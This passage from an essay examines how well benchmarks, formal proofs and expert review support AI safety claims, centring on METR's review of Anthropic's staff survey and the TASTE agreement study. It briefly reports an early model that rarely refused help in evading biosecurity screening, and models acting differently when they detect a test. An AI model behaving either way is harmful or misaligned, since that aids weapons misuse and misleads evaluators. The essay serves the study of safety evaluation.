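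Outside measurement would reduce the influence of the company's incentives. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, publishes its testing code and policy, and now reports both setups with labels. An outside body could do much the same with weapon questions, leaving the company less chance to train on the questions or choose a flattering setup. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon already has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The auditors that six companies promised to hire could check that the testers had followed their own procedures.

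But good rules can conflict. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, keeping 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final test. A company with 300 questions might therefore keep 75, and passing all 75 only shows that the failure rate is below about 4 percent. The company could accept the weaker claim, pay for more questions or do less tuning, and the guide can't prescribe one choice for everyone.

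Yu and colleagues propose borrowing the safety margin from engineering. A company would treat the failure rate in the test as the minimum and multiply it by a margin to allow for what the test missed. If the test can't rule out a rate of 1 percent and the margin is ten, the company would plan for 10 percent. This seems sensible, but the result depends heavily on the margin chosen. They suggest basing it on how much risk people will tolerate in that field, or on experts' estimates of how much worse things could get in real use. The company would therefore need its panel again to choose the margin.

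The guide also covers less than a safety claim does. It deals with automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, studies of how much it helps real people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. The International Network may cover some of these later, but for now its rules are most detailed for the steps that were already the most mechanical.

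### Computer-checked proof

The most mechanical way to establish a claim is probably a computer-checked proof. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the writer was a famous mathematician, a student or an AI model. A proof can also cover every possible input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do.

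People still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted to prove. Suppose a programmer proves that her sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. The same theorem would hold for a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would be right to accept the proof, because it checks only the theorem she wrote, and she forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

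Mathematicians often have less trouble here because they agree on the statement long before anyone proves it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been famous for well over a century when Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced the proof that Faisal mentions. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this model will not give serious help to someone making a weapon".

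A company could prove a narrower claim, for example that its filter blocks every message containing any of 500 chemical names. The proof would cover every possible message. But a user could still describe a chemical without naming it, and the company would have to ask its specialists whether those were the right 500 names.

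## How much does agreement among experts support a safety claim?

The support that expert agreement gives a safety claim depends mostly on how likely the experts would have been to notice, and say so, if the claim were false. That likelihood varies a good deal with the kind of review.

In journal and conference review, the most familiar kind, an editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who decide whether its methods support its conclusions but rarely rerun the experiments. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues criticised had all passed review at leading conferences. Review can also take months, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

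Some companies write a report arguing that their model is safe and let an outside organisation review it. These reviewers may see unpublished evidence that a journal's reviewers would not, but the company decides what to show them. A company can also survey its own staff, who have usually worked with the model more than anyone else but are paid by the firm that wants to release it.

Finally, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on a panel of roughly a hundred experts to summarise research for governments. One company would find it hard to sway so many people. But such panels mostly work from published research, so they can say more about whether safety tests are reliable in general than about whether next month's model is safe.

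### A staff survey and its outside reviewers

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

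METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

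If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance, each would have ticked that box, and the survey would have been unanimous even though nobody would call a 40 percent risk very low.

The employees weren't unanimous at first, either. Five gave some other answer, so Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) points out in the summary of its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

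Anthropic agreed to share evidence with a small team at METR as part of a pilot; no regulator had appointed METR. The team saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. It could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in Anthropic's original report did not establish this. The reviewers had other reasons for agreeing, including their own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly claimed that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the report's evidence, they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

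### What specialists can do that a test can't

METR's verdict illustrates a strength of peer judgement. A fixed rule would have passed or failed the report, whereas the reviewers could reject an argument and still accept its conclusion on other grounds. They could also weigh kinds of evidence that have no common scale, such as a survey, test scores and several months without reported problems.

METR also noticed a gap in Anthropic's question that even a perfect answer would not have covered. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. That would fall short of full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

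Specialists can also respond quickly to unexpected findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how a team of biosecurity specialists got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, about three weeks before its release. The model was protected by its training to refuse dangerous requests and by separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

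The specialists found this with a benchmark, so their finding doesn't show that judgement works better than measurement. But every version with the full safeguards had always refused, so anyone who ran the same benchmark only on the finished product would have seen nothing wrong.

### How often do safety researchers agree?

These examples don't show how reliable expert judgement usually is, because most safety questions have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better, which is easier to measure than reliability. They wanted to find out whether AI models could make the same judgements, so they needed human answers to score the models against.

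Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The timetable allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo work and another four for discussion.

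Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal 53 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. Discussion didn't raise the overall figure. But among judgements a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after it. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57 percent, so discussion seems to have added something beyond pooling their opinions. This is Douglas's distinction between interactive and concordant agreement. The 59, 68 and 57 percent figures each rest on 70 comparisons or fewer, so some of the improvement may be luck.

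The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by cause. In 17 percent of them, somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about how future AI systems will behave, and 21 percent came from weighing importance, practicality and novelty differently. Disagreements of these last two kinds can remain even when researchers understand each other perfectly.

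For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while feeling strongly confident about both. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would match the answers 77 percent of the time, though dropping different pairs would have put the estimate between 70 and 82 percent. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

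So the 77 percent describes cases that at least one expert found easy. It does not measure the general reliability of AI safety researchers, who initially agreed barely more often than chance.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answers 60 percent of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so small differences in this range mean little. One reason for the low scores was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Another was the order of the proposals, since swapping the two could shift the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points.

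### Agreeing and being right

A model that matched all 92 answers would have shown that it can predict what these researchers prefer, but not that the proposals they prefer would lead to better research. When models rated the same pairs for importance and novelty, the researchers' preferences followed the novelty ratings more closely than the importance ratings. The researchers may have overvalued novelty, or the models may be bad at rating importance. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because its correct answers are defined as the researchers' preferences.

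The agreement rate also doesn't show how accurate the researchers are. Suppose two judges choose between two proposals, and each is right 87 percent of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77 percent. But two independent judges who are each right only 13 percent of the time would agree just as often.

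Now suppose judges really are right 77 percent of the time, and a company asks three of them whether its model is safe. If they err independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.77³, or about 0.46, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.77² × 0.23, or about 0.41. A majority is therefore right about 87 percent of the time. (The last example gave the same figure by coincidence.) If the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right 77 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

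Real experts' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose that one claim in ten rests on a mistake that everyone in the field makes, and that the judges err independently on the rest. The majority of a panel of 25 would then be right at most 90 percent of the time, however good its members were on the other claims, and adding more people with the same training would not raise that limit. If all their errors were independent, 25 judges who were each right 77 percent of the time would almost never reach a wrong majority.

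An experiment can sometimes expose a mistake like that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and checked the result on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

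Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help them. A panel choosing in advance between the human and machine ideas might well have backed the human ones.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could check whether a fix worked with a benchmark rather than rely on a fallible person. Their study compares people and machines at inventing fixes, while TASTE is about judging proposals, so the two results don't conflict. Baig and colleagues note that other studies have scored research judgement by how experiments turned out. Such a test could help show whether the models judge research badly or only fail to predict particular people's tastes.

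Safety claims shouldn't have to wait for a decisive experiment, because benchmarks have their own defects and nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model will cause a catastrophe. Expert judgement matters most for claims like this, but these are also the claims for which its quality is hardest to check.

### Longino's conditions

Outsiders who can't check whether experts are right can at least check how the experts reached agreement. Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) sets out four conditions a community must meet before its agreement deserves to count as objective. The community needs recognised avenues for criticism, standards that critics and their targets share, a record of changing its beliefs in response to criticism, and equality of intellectual authority, so that no view wins just because its supporters have more power.

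METR's review had an avenue for criticism, though a narrow one. The reviewers published their objections, and Anthropic removed nothing from them. But the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR disclosed this and says it wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information without being able to block a whole review. When a company can veto publication, readers of a published review can't tell how many harsher ones never appeared. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if this one had not been published.

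The employees had less opportunity to criticise. They could answer the survey and discuss their answers with the people running it. Outsiders learned about the flaws in its questions because METR had seen them.

In both cases, the people involved didn't fully share a standard. Anthropic said that some of the five employees had judged a different threshold from the one it meant, so the 16 answers didn't all address the same question. METR published its criteria for grading the report, but the two organisations apparently had different ideas of what it takes to show that a risk is "very low". The lowest threshold in the survey was 50 percent, and METR suggested adding an answer for a chance below 1 percent.

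Anthropic responded to criticism. METR expected it to correct the description of the employee who hadn't answered and to call the improvements to the model's software "modest". These changes fixed the report's wording, but the survey still had 16 respondents and no answer below "<50%".

In the survey, Anthropic followed up with the employees whose answers implied more risk, and there is no sign that it asked the others whether they had underestimated the risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. A follow-up can correct a misunderstanding without pressure, but if the company looks for misunderstandings only among people who are worried, the corrected result will still be biased towards a finding of safety.

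Both reviews are weakest on equality of authority. The employees were answering their employer, on a form whose title and introduction stated that it would help decide whether the model reached a higher risk level. Many employees of AI companies also stand to gain if their company does well. METR's staff were in a better position, and their willingness to call the evidence inadequate is good evidence that they could disagree. Still, METR relied on Anthropic for documents, and reviewers who hope to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism. The review also doesn't mention METR's funding, which a reader would want to know.

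Restricted access makes all of this harder to judge. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report, so an outside group could at least see what the public version left out. METR has also run a pilot in which it assessed the risks itself instead of reviewing a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful, but readers still have to take METR's word for it.

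Outside review may also depend on someone requesting it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Can outsiders recognise a consensus?

Jurors face a similar problem when a lawsuit depends on whether a chemical causes cancer. Each side brings an expert, and the jurors have to choose between them without understanding the science. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), the law professor Edward Cheng proposes that courts defer to the relevant scientific community instead. Jurors would decide whether the scientists who study the question believe that the chemical causes cancer, rather than decide for themselves whether it does.

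The sociologist Robert Evans replied that laypeople may be unable to identify the consensus. They would have to know which scientists count, and whether a dissenter has raised an unresolved objection or one that the field dealt with years ago. Specialists often learn this from talking to each other, and a juror who reads two confidently written papers may have no way to tell.

Cheng's rule probably works best for general claims about AI safety. Many researchers can examine the claim that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and an outsider can find out roughly what those researchers think. Evans's objection is much stronger for a claim about one new model. Only a small team at METR saw Anthropic's unpublished evidence, so there was no wider community to defer to.

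To interpret agreement between even two organisations, an outsider has to ask why the reviewers agreed. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 but found the evidence inadequate. Someone who heard only one of these findings might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had proved its case or that the model was dangerous. METR relied partly on the months of public use since the model's release, evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release it.
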